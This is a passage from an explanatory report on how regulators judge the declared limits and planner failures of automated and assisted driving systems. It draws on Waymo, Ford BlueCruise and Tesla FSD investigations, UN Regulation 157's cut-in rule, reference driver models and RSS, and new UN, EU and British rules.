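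Because a driverless car has no driver to take over, the EU regulation requires it to carry out the manoeuvre alone and alert its operator. But stopping is not always safe. During power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars halted in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). A developer therefore has to show both that the car will stop and where it will stop.

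User expectations matter most when a person is the backup. UN Regulation 171, which has covered driver assistance systems since 2024, forbids manufacturers to mislead customers about a system's capabilities or level of automation. The United States does not apply the UN regulations, so American investigators must address the problem through recall law.

### A car that saw the water

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed", according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), and nobody was hurt.

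The car therefore detected that it might be at a limit, but it only slowed down, as it should for a puddle, when it should have stopped because the water's depth was unknown. Waymo left the form's space for the cause empty, as in its closed-lane filing, and did not explain why it confined the problem to faster roads. Perhaps the planner treats stopping on a fast road as dangerous because of traffic behind, and so creeps forward. If so, the developers gave the planner a poor trade-off between two hazards, as in the school-bus recall.

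On 20 April 2026, the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The recall applied to the driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026", so a car could have the defect on the morning of 20 April and an interim remedy by the evening without any change to its planner. For this recall, the limits on where and when the cars could drive were therefore part of the product.

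Waymo called the narrower scope an interim remedy. NHTSA's 11 May letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), listed the final remedy as not yet supplied and required an amended report. A Waymo spokesperson told IBTimes UK that the company was working on "additional software safeguards" and limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur. The company's San Antonio service was still suspended then. The June recall over closed freeway lanes also began with an interim restriction, according to NHTSA.

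These events are only weak evidence that a regulator would reject a narrower ODD as a permanent remedy, because Waymo itself had promised more. But there is a good engineering reason to want more than a narrower ODD. The new restrictions work only where Waymo can predict a flood, and no forecast includes a burst water main on a dry day. A car that met one would respond as it did before the interim remedy, which only reduced how often cars encounter deep water.

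### BlueCruise and the stationary car

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, which Ford calls Blue Zones, but the driver must keep watching the road. BlueCruise manages speed with adaptive cruise control, which slows the car behind slower traffic. According to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), Ford designed the cruise control not to respond to stationary objects when the car is approaching them at 62 mph or more.

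Ford set this limit because radar measures the speed of moving things well but is poor at telling a stopped car from a bridge or a road sign, particularly far away. A car that brakes hard for a bridge endangers the traffic behind it. As an invented example, suppose a car passes 30 signs and bridges every 100 kilometres, and its sensors mistake one in 100,000 for a stopped vehicle. In 3 million kilometres it would pass 900,000 of them and brake for nothing nine times. If a vehicle really blocked its lane once in that distance, the car would brake wrongly nine times for each time it braked correctly. If its sensors made a tenth as many of these mistakes, the two would be about equal. An assessor asked to accept this limit would want the real figures, and updated ones whenever the sensors improved.

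In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars running hands-free BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night, one in San Antonio and the other in Philadelphia, killing three people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, found that neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered (*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary*, 2026). The San Antonio car was travelling at 74.7 mph on a road with a 70 mph limit, and the Philadelphia car at about 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit.

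The NTSB gives the threshold for cruise control as 65 mph rather than 62, but both cars were going faster than that. It defines a stationary vehicle as one that the sensors have never interpreted as moving. The cars also had separate automatic emergency braking, which works at any speed but brakes only when data from the same camera and radar give a high level of confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach that level for a stationary vehicle in conditions like these. The emergency braking therefore had the same weakness that had led Ford to restrict the cruise control.

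Ford's limit was a speed, 62 mph, which is precise and easy to detect because a car always measures its own speed. But BlueCruise did nothing when it reached that limit. It offered hands-free driving up to 80 mph and a hands-on mode up to 113 mph, and from 62 mph upwards it kept driving without responding to stationary vehicles. Ford could have capped hands-free driving at 62 mph, although a car driving at that speed on a road with a 70 mph limit would create some risk of its own and annoy its owner.

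Ford also did not tell owners about the threshold. Its manual warned that the cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system" and that drivers must keep their eyes on the road, but it did not mention that the car would not slow for stationary vehicles when traveling at highway speed. NHTSA's review of Ford's partly automated models found 32 crashes and 2,004 reports of other incidents. The agency noticed a trend of complaints that cruise control had failed to respond to a stopped or slow vehicle, which drivers often described as unexpected. These complaints show that some drivers misunderstood the system, but not how common the misunderstanding was, because people who complain are not a random sample of drivers.

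The driver-monitoring camera was supposed to make up for the system's limits. It warned drivers who looked away from the road continuously for more than five seconds, in which time a car at 74.7 mph covers 167 metres. A brief glance at the road reset the timer. In San Antonio the driver kept looking at the navigation screen, with short glances back at the road. In Philadelphia the driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. The camera could not distinguish looking at a phone held in the line of sight from looking at the road.

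The NTSB distinguished the sensors' limits from Ford's use of them. It concluded that the conditions of both crashes were likely outside the capabilities of the collision avoidance systems then available, and that the systems' failure to respond was "not unexpected". It named the drivers' failures to respond as the probable causes, and linked them to distraction and overreliance on the automation, and in Philadelphia also to impairment. The contributing factors included the system's inability to detect and respond to the stopped car in San Antonio, and Ford's poor integration of speed control in Philadelphia. The NTSB also criticised design choices that Ford could have made differently with the same sensors. Ford let drivers switch off emergency braking while BlueCruise was running, set the cruise speed up to 20 mph above the speed limit, and use hands-free mode in work zones with reduced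 speed limits.

The NTSB approved of how Ford uses the map to restrict hands-free mode to Blue Zones, because the restriction does not depend on drivers obeying a rule. Ford could therefore enforce a limit, but it did so only for location and not for speed. The NTSB recommended that Ford require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is running, and that the Department of Transportation issue guidelines for manufacturers to set maximum speeds based on what their systems can do.

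The accepted limit will change in September 2029, when a federal standard, FMVSS 127, begins to apply to most new cars. Emergency braking will have to avoid a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, and at least activate at speeds up to about 90 mph, including at night. The NTSB estimated how this might have changed the San Antonio crash. To stop from 62 mph, a car must begin braking 146 feet (45 metres) away. If the Ford, travelling at 74 mph, had begun braking at that distance, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph, and the estimated probability of a serious or fatal injury would have fallen from about 76% to under 1%. The standard does not specify how much a car must slow down from above 62 mph, so the benefit there is uncertain. But a new car in 2030 will violate the standard if it is designed so that it does not brake at all for a stationary vehicle at 70 mph, a failure the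 industry treated as a sensor limit in 2022.

In January 2025, NHTSA opened its own engineering analysis, the more detailed stage of a defect inquiry, covering about 129,000 Mach-E cars. It had already found that the limits on detecting stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night "appear to be factors" in the crashes and in several near misses. The analysis is meant partly to evaluate whether drivers can respond when events exceed those limits. The declared limits are therefore acceptable only if drivers can compensate for them.

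### Whether Tesla's system notices that it cannot see

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is also a Level 2 system despite its name. Since Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it has relied on cameras alone, and glare, fog or dust can obscure a camera's view. Tesla added a degradation detection system that is supposed to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

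NHTSA opened a preliminary inquiry into Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes. By March 2026 it included nine crashes, one of them fatal, and NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) announced the inquiry's upgrade to an engineering analysis. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

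The engineering analysis aims to assess whether the system can detect degradation and "alert the driver with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026). This is narrower than asking whether FSD drives well in fog. A camera-only system that cannot drive in fog could still have an acceptable limit if it recognised fog early and handed control to the driver. In its 2 July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA defines the alleged defect as a failure to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately.

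The letter includes questions about how much time passes from when an obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it, until it warns the driver, and until it disengages. Each interval matters in a hypothetical case where a car travels at 30 metres per second (67 mph) into low sun towards a stopped vehicle 200 metres ahead. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 64 metres to stop.

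| Time to recognise the glare | Time to sound the alert | Distance left at the alert | Time left for the driver to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 second | 140 m | 2.5 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 1 second | 80 m | 0.5 seconds |

Both systems detect the glare and alert the driver before the crash. A developer could truthfully report that each had detected its limit, but only the faster system gives a driver who was looking away a realistic chance to brake.

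A more sensitive detector would warn earlier but also interrupt more drives unnecessarily. Tesla faces the same kind of trade-off as Ford did with false braking, so NHTSA asked for counts of correct warnings, false warnings and missed conditions, and for any trade-offs Tesla observed when it reduced false warnings. It also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise at all, that is, the undeclared part of the limit.

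Tesla began an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. There may have been more than nine, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling had kept the company from identifying crashes uniformly. Tesla has also announced a technique called direct photon counting, which it says removes the effect of glare, but in March NHTSA did not yet know which cars had it.

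NHTSA is also examining whether drivers understand the limit. It asked Tesla why a 2024 update changed the warning for degraded FSD from red to yellow and removed its chime. In its letter, NHTSA quotes 15 public statements by the company or Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied to a complaint about fog, rain and sunlight by writing that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Tesla does state in a footnote on its website that the driver must supervise and that the car is not autonomous.

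Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), which still described the inquiry as under way in October. NHTSA can close the inquiry or seek a recall. In its letter, NHTSA also asks Tesla whether it intends to file a recall for each change it has made to the detection system and, if not, why not.

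The same article reports a crash that month in Fairfield, California, where a Tesla drove through a freeway closure and hit a police car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Nobody has confirmed from the car's data that FSD was on, and poor visibility may have played no part. If the driver's account is right, a warning about degraded cameras could have helped only if it woke him.

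### Medical devices and the claims on the label

US medical device rules define failure partly by the manufacturer's own claims. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Under 21 CFR 803.3, a malfunction is a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. The specifications "include all claims made in the labeling for the device", and the intended performance depends on the use for which the manufacturer labels or markets it.

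Automated insulin dosing is a good comparison with driving because the software chooses an action from a description of the body. A sensor under the skin of a person with diabetes estimates glucose every few minutes, an algorithm predicts future levels, and a pump adjusts the insulin dose. Too much insulin can make the user unconscious within hours.

Several of these systems use Dexcom's G6 sensor, which reads too high in people who take hydroxyurea, a drug for some cancers and sickle cell disease. Its label warns them of this. Acetaminophen, a common painkiller, interfered with earlier sensors, but the G6 label states that users can take up to 1 gram every six hours and still rely on the readings.

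Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user's true glucose is 90 milligrams per decilitre and the sensor reads 200. The algorithm responds with one unit of insulin, which lowers this user's glucose by 50, to a dangerous 40. If the user was taking hydroxyurea, the sensor behaved as its label had warned, so it is hard to call the reading a malfunction. If the user had taken 1 gram of acetaminophen, the sensor did not perform as its label claimed, and the reading was a malfunction. The algorithm did the same thing in both cases, and classifying the event does not require finding a fault in it or settling whether a trained model can have one.

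This definition would classify some car failures differently. According to the manual, Ford's forward warning and emergency braking detect vehicles, moving or stationary, at speeds up to the car's maximum. In San Antonio the stopped Honda probably had its taillights and hazard lights on, and the Ford neither warned nor braked in time. Under the FDA's wording, that looks like a malfunction, although Ford could point to the manual's list of conditions that reduce performance. If a Tesla failed to cope with a whiteout, the statement about whiteouts would make that a failure to perform as marketed. US vehicle law has no such rule, and NHTSA has to show an unreasonable risk instead.

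Because this definition depends on a manufacturer's claims, a manufacturer can avoid malfunctions by claiming little. Two other FDA rules limit this. For devices such as these, the agency reviews the proposed label before the device goes on sale, so it would notice if the label excluded half the likely users. A manufacturer must also report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, even when the cause was user error or the label itself. If the person taking hydroxyurea ended up in hospital, the company would have to report it despite the warning, and the FDA could then see that the warning was not working.

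### Whether a developer can define failures away

A car company might likewise narrow its ODD after every failure, for example by excluding drizzle after the planner hits a cyclist in drizzle. If it did this enough times, the system would have a perfect record, but in an ODD too narrow for anyone to use.

Some exclusions describe the planner's failure instead of the operating conditions, such as "all streets except where the planner misjudges a gap." An assessor can check for this by asking whether a person who knew the conditions, but not what the planner did, could tell whether the car was inside its ODD. If not, the assessor can reject the limit.

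Other limits are clear but unenforceable. If a taxi company declared that its cars do not operate near stopped school buses, it would have to keep them off residential streets on school mornings, because a car could turn any corner there and come upon a stopped bus. The same applies to unannounced lane closures and officers directing traffic. If a condition can arise without warning on a road where the car may drive, the developer has to make the car handle it, if only by stopping safely. This is why UN Regulation 157 treats roadworks and bad weather as events for which the system must be ready.

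The way a developer counts failures can also hide them. A hypothetical fleet has 10 failures per million kilometres, 8 of them in heavy rain, which makes up 4% of the distance. The developer excludes heavy rain. Forecasts keep the cars out of nine tenths of it, but the cars still drive in the rest, which starts during a trip.

| | Distance | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the new ODD | 960,000 km | 2 |
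| Heavy rain that began mid-trip | 4,000 km | 0.8 |
| Total | 964,000 km | 2.8 |

The narrower ODD is safer, because failures fall from 10 to 2.8. But a developer that counts only failures inside the ODD reports 2 and omits the other 0.8, more than a quarter of the total. An assessor should therefore count all failures from the start of a trip until the car has parked, even if the weather changes on the way. Otherwise, UL 4600's attention to how a car leaves its ODD would serve no purpose.

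Regulators can also hold a company to its ODD. Under the rules that California adopted in 2018, a company applying for a driverless permit has to disclose its ODD and certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside it. After that, leaving the ODD is itself a breach, and the company cannot redraw the ODD to exclude a crash that has already happened. US recall law is a further check because it covers performance in foreseeable use, not only in the conditions the manufacturer recommends. For a crash inside the ODD, there is a separate test of whether a good driver could have prevented it.

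Commercial pressure also discourages narrow ODDs, since a taxi that stops for every shower loses customers to competitors that keep driving. Developers deserve little credit for this, because the same pressure discourages them from stopping when they should and gives them reason to keep their limits wide, or vague enough to interpret generously when demand is high. Ford let its hands-free mode run to 80 mph, well past the speed at which cruise control stopped responding to stationary vehicles. That choice is easier to explain by customer demand on 70 mph roads than by the capabilities of the sensors.

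Whether a limit is accepted also depends on when it was declared. Waymo restricted its cars from flood-prone roads after one had driven into the water, and reported the restriction as a remedy for a defect. If it had excluded such roads before the first trip, and the cars had reliably stayed off them, there might have been nothing to recall. A restriction that follows a failure can still be the right response, and regulators should want companies to impose one the same day, as Waymo did. But it does not make the earlier failure an accepted limit, because nobody had accepted that limit when the car drove in.

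Companies also restore conditions they had removed from their ODDs, as Waymo did when its cars returned to freeways in June. To lift a restriction safely, a developer has to show that the car now handles the excluded condition. A period without incidents under the restriction does not show this, because the car did not encounter the condition. The evidence has to come from simulation, closed tracks or supervised driving in that condition.

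## Comparing the planner with a competent driver

A car can crash without having driven badly, even inside its operational design domain (ODD), where no declared limit excuses the crash. Another driver may swerve into its path and leave no room to stop. Regulators separate such crashes from the planner's own failures by asking what a competent and careful human driver would have done in the same situation. A collision that this driver would have avoided counts against the system, and any other is part of the residual risk that the approval accepts.

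### Foreseeable and preventable

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) prohibits an active lane-keeping system from causing any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation lists a load falling from a truck among the events that developers should expect, so a collision with a fallen mattress is foreseeable. Whether it is preventable depends on the distance. At 100 km/h, an attentive driver can stop for a mattress 150 metres ahead, but nobody can stop for one that lands 10 metres ahead.

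The regulation also requires the system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another one. Human ability is therefore a minimum. A planner that crashes when its radar would have let it stop in time fails this requirement, even if a human driver would also have crashed.

This test ignores the cause of the failure. Suppose a planner contains the reversed subtraction from the earlier merging example, and a van swerves in front of it so closely that no driver could have stopped. The collision does not count against the system under Regulation 157, but ISO 26262 still requires the developer to fix the subtraction.

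### The cut-in rule

For a few common situations, the regulation uses numerical criteria instead of an imagined driver. The most detailed rule, included in the text that took effect on 4 January 2023, covers a cut-in, in which a slower vehicle moves from the next lane into the car's lane. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists later supplements, which deal with data storage and transitional provisions.

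The rule follows from a short calculation. Suppose the car closes on a van at a relative speed of v metres per second, keeps its speed for 0.35 seconds, and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared until it is no faster than the van. It gains 0.35v metres on the van before braking and v²/(2 × 6) metres during braking, so it avoids contact if the gap d satisfies

d > 0.35v + v²/(2 × 6)

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until contact if neither vehicle changes speed, which is d/v. Dividing both sides by v gives the regulation's formula:

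TTC > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35

If the TTC exceeds this value when the van enters the lane, the car has to avoid the collision. At a relative speed of 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, the threshold is 0.93 + 0.35 = 1.28 seconds, which is a gap of about 14 metres. The threshold rises quickly with relative speed:

| Relative speed | Threshold TTC | Threshold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.81 s | 4.5 m |
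| 40 km/h | 1.28 s | 14.2 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.74 s | 29.0 m |
| 80 km/h | 2.20 s | 48.9 m |

The rule applies only if the van holds a constant speed lower than the car's and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the TTC is measured. The TTC is measured when the outside of the van's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The 0.72-second condition explains how the delay can be as short as 0.35 seconds, when human drivers usually need longer than that to react. The car has that time to notice the van before the delay begins, which makes about 1.07 seconds in all.

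In two invented collisions, the car is travelling at 100 km/h and the van at 60 km/h. In the first, the van enters the lane 18 metres ahead, so the TTC is 1.62 seconds. The car could have matched the van's speed with almost 4 metres to spare, so the collision counts against the system. In the second, the van enters 11 metres ahead, so the TTC is 0.99 seconds. Even a car that braked exactly as the formula assumes would hit the van at a relative speed of about 22 km/h, so the rule does not require the car to avoid the collision.

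The second planner can still fail the regulation, which requires the system to act to minimise risk in every situation and forbids it to switch itself off or change its control strategy unreasonably when a collision looks unavoidable. If the car's log shows an impact at 38 km/h, the car hardly braked. No planner could have prevented that collision from the point of entry, but a better one would have made it much less severe.

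A cut-in outside the side conditions is not automatically excused. If the van brakes as it enters the lane, the formula no longer applies, and the assessor has to return to the general test of what was foreseeable and preventable.

The formula also takes the car's speed as given. If the car in the second collision had been passing the slower lane at 80 km/h, the relative speed would have been 20 km/h, the TTC at 11 metres would have been almost 2 seconds, and the rule would have required the car to avoid the van. The planner's earlier choice of speed therefore helped make the collision unpreventable. The regulation addresses this in a separate clause, which requires anticipatory behaviour, for example towards pedestrians and vehicles that may cut in, but sets no numerical limit.

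### Simulated drivers

Where no formula applies, an assessor can put a simulated human driver into the same scene and see whether the driver crashes. An annex to Regulation 157 contains two such reference driver models, which developers and assessors may use as guidance. They cover cut-ins, sudden braking by the vehicle ahead, and cut-outs, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary one. Both models can brake but not steer.

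*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) describes how two human benchmark models work. The first, the competent and careful driver model, ignores another vehicle that stays within 0.375 metres of the centre of its own lane. Once the vehicle leaves that zone, the simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and it brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. Its deceleration then reaches 7.6 metres per second squared within 0.6 seconds.

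These times stay the same however abruptly the other vehicle moves. Suppose a van 1.9 metres wide drives in the centre of a lane 3.5 metres wide, with its side 0.8 metres from the marking. When the van leaves the zone, its side is 0.425 metres from the marking, and the simulated driver brakes 1.15 seconds later at the earliest. If the van drifts at 0.5 metres per second, its side is then 0.15 metres over the marking. If it swerves at 1.5 metres per second, its side is 1.3 metres over and already in the car's path.

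The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, increases its braking gradually rather than braking hard at a single threshold. It first checks whether the other vehicle's predicted path will cross its own and whether the gap could become unsafe. If so, it calculates two numbers between 0 and 1. The proactive number rises as the gap shrinks from one that needs only comfortable braking to one that needs hard braking. The critical number stays at 0 unless a crash is imminent. While it is 0, braking is proportional to the proactive number, up to 4 metres per second squared, so a proactive number of 0.5 produces braking at 2 metres per second squared. When a crash is imminent, the model brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared.

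Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) replaces the simulated driver with rules of conduct. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance systems, published it in 2017. Its best-known rule sets the minimum distance that a car must keep behind another:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the rear car and w is the speed of the front car. During the response time ρ, the rear car may still be accelerating at a, and it then brakes at no less than b. The front car may meanwhile brake at up to B. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

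For the car at 100 km/h and the van at 60 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the distance is

13.9 + 0.25 + 69.0 − 17.4 ≈ 66 metres

The cut-in rule's threshold for the same two vehicles is 14 metres. It is lower mostly because the cut-in rule assumes that the van keeps its speed, whereas RSS assumes that the van might brake to a standstill at any moment. RSS does not hold the car responsible for a gap that the van created. A van that enters 18 metres ahead has broken a rule against reckless cutting in, and the car has to respond within ρ and brake at b or more until it has restored the distance. A collision counts against the planner if the car failed to do this.

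An investigator can check a log against RSS without guessing what a person would have noticed, but the result depends on the chosen parameter values. With b = 4 instead of 6, the minimum distance in the example rises from 66 to 100 metres, so a planner that kept 80 metres would be in breach at b = 4 but not at b = 6.

### Testing the models against real drivers

Olleja and colleagues were the first to test either of the regulation's two models on real emergencies, which were cut-ins. Mattas and colleagues, who developed the Fuzzy Safety Model, had earlier compared the two models only on ordinary motorway traffic filmed by a drone.

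Olleja and colleagues used the SHRP2 study, in which cameras and sensors recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 American volunteers for up to three years. They started from near-crashes, selected by an earlier project, in which a slower vehicle abruptly moved in front of the volunteer. That project had removed events in which the driver was distracted or steered instead of braking. After further exclusions, mostly for poor video, 38 near-crashes remained. Olleja and colleagues reconstructed the other vehicle's path by marking its position in the video.

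They then removed the volunteer's reaction from each event. The simulated car kept a constant speed from the moment the volunteer began to slow down until one of the models braked, while the other vehicle repeated its original path. With no braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

| Result in 38 events | Competent and careful driver model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the volunteer | 7 | 28 |
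| Braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |

The competent and careful driver model braked a median of 0.5 seconds later than the volunteers. Its three crashes happened when the other vehicle moved sideways quickly, which is when its fixed reaction time does the most harm. The Fuzzy Safety Model braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier than the volunteers and crashed in none of the events. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds earlier, and once it braked for a vehicle two lanes away.

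The two errors affect a planner's classification in opposite ways. If a planner crashes in one of the three events in which the slower model also crashes, an assessor who relies on that model will call the collision unpreventable, although an ordinary volunteer avoided it. The more sensitive model can be unfair to the developer. If a vehicle drifts slightly in its lane and swerves two seconds later, that model has already slowed for the drift, so the assessor may call a collision preventable when even a careful human would not have avoided it.

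The evidence against the competent and careful driver model is good, despite the small sample. Three crashes in 24 dangerous events is 13%, and the true rate could be from about 3% to 32%. But the volunteers were not selected for skill, so a model of a competent driver should do at least as well as they did.

The evidence that the Fuzzy Safety Model is too cautious is weaker. SHRP2 identified near-crashes partly by hard braking, so its data probably omit drivers who saw the van drifting and eased off early. The volunteers may therefore have braked later than the most careful drivers. However, Mattas and colleagues found that their model also braked in ordinary traffic for vehicles that never left their lanes, which few competent drivers would do often.

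Olleja and colleagues conclude that regulators should not rely on such models without better validation on both crashes and near-crashes. They suggest adding a measure of urgency, such as how fast the other vehicle is moving sideways. They also mention NIEON, a newer Waymo model of an unimpaired road user whose eyes are on the conflict.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car without passengers hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were waiting at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between that vehicle and the large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph, braked, and struck her near its right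 headlight. She reported minor injuries.

Waymo reports in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's own peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo presents the difference as a safety benefit.

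This is plausible as a statement about braking. If both the car and the modelled driver brake at 8 metres per second squared, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.2 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 1.2 metres. At 17 mph, a car travels the 2-metre difference in about a quarter of a second, and a computer can easily react that much faster than a person. But Waymo built both the car and the model, and the model's result depends on the driver's assumed reaction time.

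NHTSA is investigating the car's approach as well as its braking. According to the *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened investigation PE26001 five days after the crash, the agency is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution". It notes that the crash happened at the normal drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The inquiry covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles and includes the system's intended behavior near schools.

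A comparison that starts at 17 mph cannot answer this, because it presumably gives the human driver the same speed as the car. A more careful driver might have been going more slowly. The effect is easy to estimate, since braking with the same force over the same distance removes the same amount from the square of the speed. Here that amount is

17² − 6² = 253

A car that began braking at the same spot with the same force would have stopped before it reached the girl if it had been going slower than about 15.9 mph (√253). This figure is rough because the speeds are rounded, but it is close to the 15 mph limit of a nearby school zone. According to the NTSB, the crash happened about 40 feet past the end of that zone, in a 25 mph school zone.

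Waymo's car was therefore well below the posted limit, and many human drivers would have gone faster. A rule also cannot require a car to be able to stop for every child who might run out. A child running at 3 metres per second covers the 1.5 metres between a parked car and the path of a passing one in half a second. If the passing car takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it can slow by only 1.6 metres per second in the remaining time. To be sure of stopping in time, it would have to pass every parked car at less than 4 mph.

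A careful driver slows down where a child is likely to appear, such as beside a queue of parents' cars outside a school at 8:30. A planner can do the same only if its developers made school hours, crossing guards or nearby children affect its choice of speed. RSS also has a rule that calls for caution where visibility is limited. If NHTSA concludes that the car should have been going slower, an engineer would probably classify the failure as a specification insufficiency, since the sensors and brakes seem to have worked.

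Research on testing also distinguishes care from competence. A survey, *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), interprets "careful" as timely awareness of risk and "competent" as driving ability, which shows mainly in critical situations. In these terms, Waymo's comparison concerns competence, while NHTSA's investigation is largely about care. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) objects that simulated tests concentrate on avoiding collisions and lack a way to evaluate good driving as a whole. A planner can therefore pass many such tests without anyone having checked how it drives before danger appears.

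NHTSA asked Waymo how it identifies school zones and sets speeds in them, how its cars recognise groups of children, and which of the system's decisions led to the collision. The public copy of Waymo's reply contains these questions but leaves out the answers. On 9 November, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) mentioned the Santa Monica investigation but reported no outcome.

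One crash with minor injuries is weak evidence by itself, but NHTSA can also examine how fast the cars drove near schools on thousands of logged trips when nobody ran into the road.

### The standard in UN, EU and British law

In June 2026, the UN vehicle forum adopted global rules that extend the comparison with a human driver from motorway lane-keeping to all automated driving. The January draft of those rules prohibits unreasonable safety risk and sets "a competent and careful human driver" as the minimum standard, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026).

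The forum adopted two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, among them the EU's members, Japan and the United Kingdom. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on 30 July and will consider it adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. UN News had reported in June that this would take about a month.

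The other text, Global Technical Regulation 26, has no direct legal force. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) on the draft explains that countries that have signed the treaty, including the United States, are expected to start bringing the rules into their own law and must give notice if they find that they cannot. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a Canadian law firm's summary, makes the same point about Canada. It adds that systems under the new rules may not modify themselves by learning on the road. This matters for comparing a planner with a driver, because the planner being assessed must be the one customers get.

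Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts of the new rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). An assessor can judge a cut-in under Regulation 157 by dividing a distance by a speed, but under Regulation 185 will often have to judge the manufacturer's argument that its planner is as good as a careful driver.

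How manufacturers should make that argument is still under discussion. In May the United Kingdom proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the standard, taking national differences into account (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026)). A fuller version, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept that does not depend on the technology. Manufacturers could use a reference driver, an approach that examines the system's behaviour, or both, and the guidance would not treat either as better.

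There is good reason for this flexibility, since Olleja and colleagues found serious problems with both models that regulators had already written down. But it also lets a manufacturer choose the comparison that suits its planner. In a case like Santa Monica, a reference driver who starts at 17 mph makes the car look good, while a check of whether the car slows down near schools at drop-off time might not. An assessor should ask for both comparisons, and for the results of any others the manufacturer tried and dropped. The working group in charge has assessments of the competent and careful driver on the agenda for its meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

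EU Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, instead defines an unreasonable risk as one that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. Read literally, this is a lower standard than comparison with a careful driver, because manual driving includes tired and distracted drivers. The regulation partly makes up for this with detailed requirements. According to its introduction, it sets the parameters of the traffic scenarios and the criteria by which authorities judge the manufacturer's safety concept and test results.

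Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires the government to publish a Statement of Safety Principles. The principles must aim for authorised vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads that are safer with automated vehicles than without them. In 2025 the government announced that it planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

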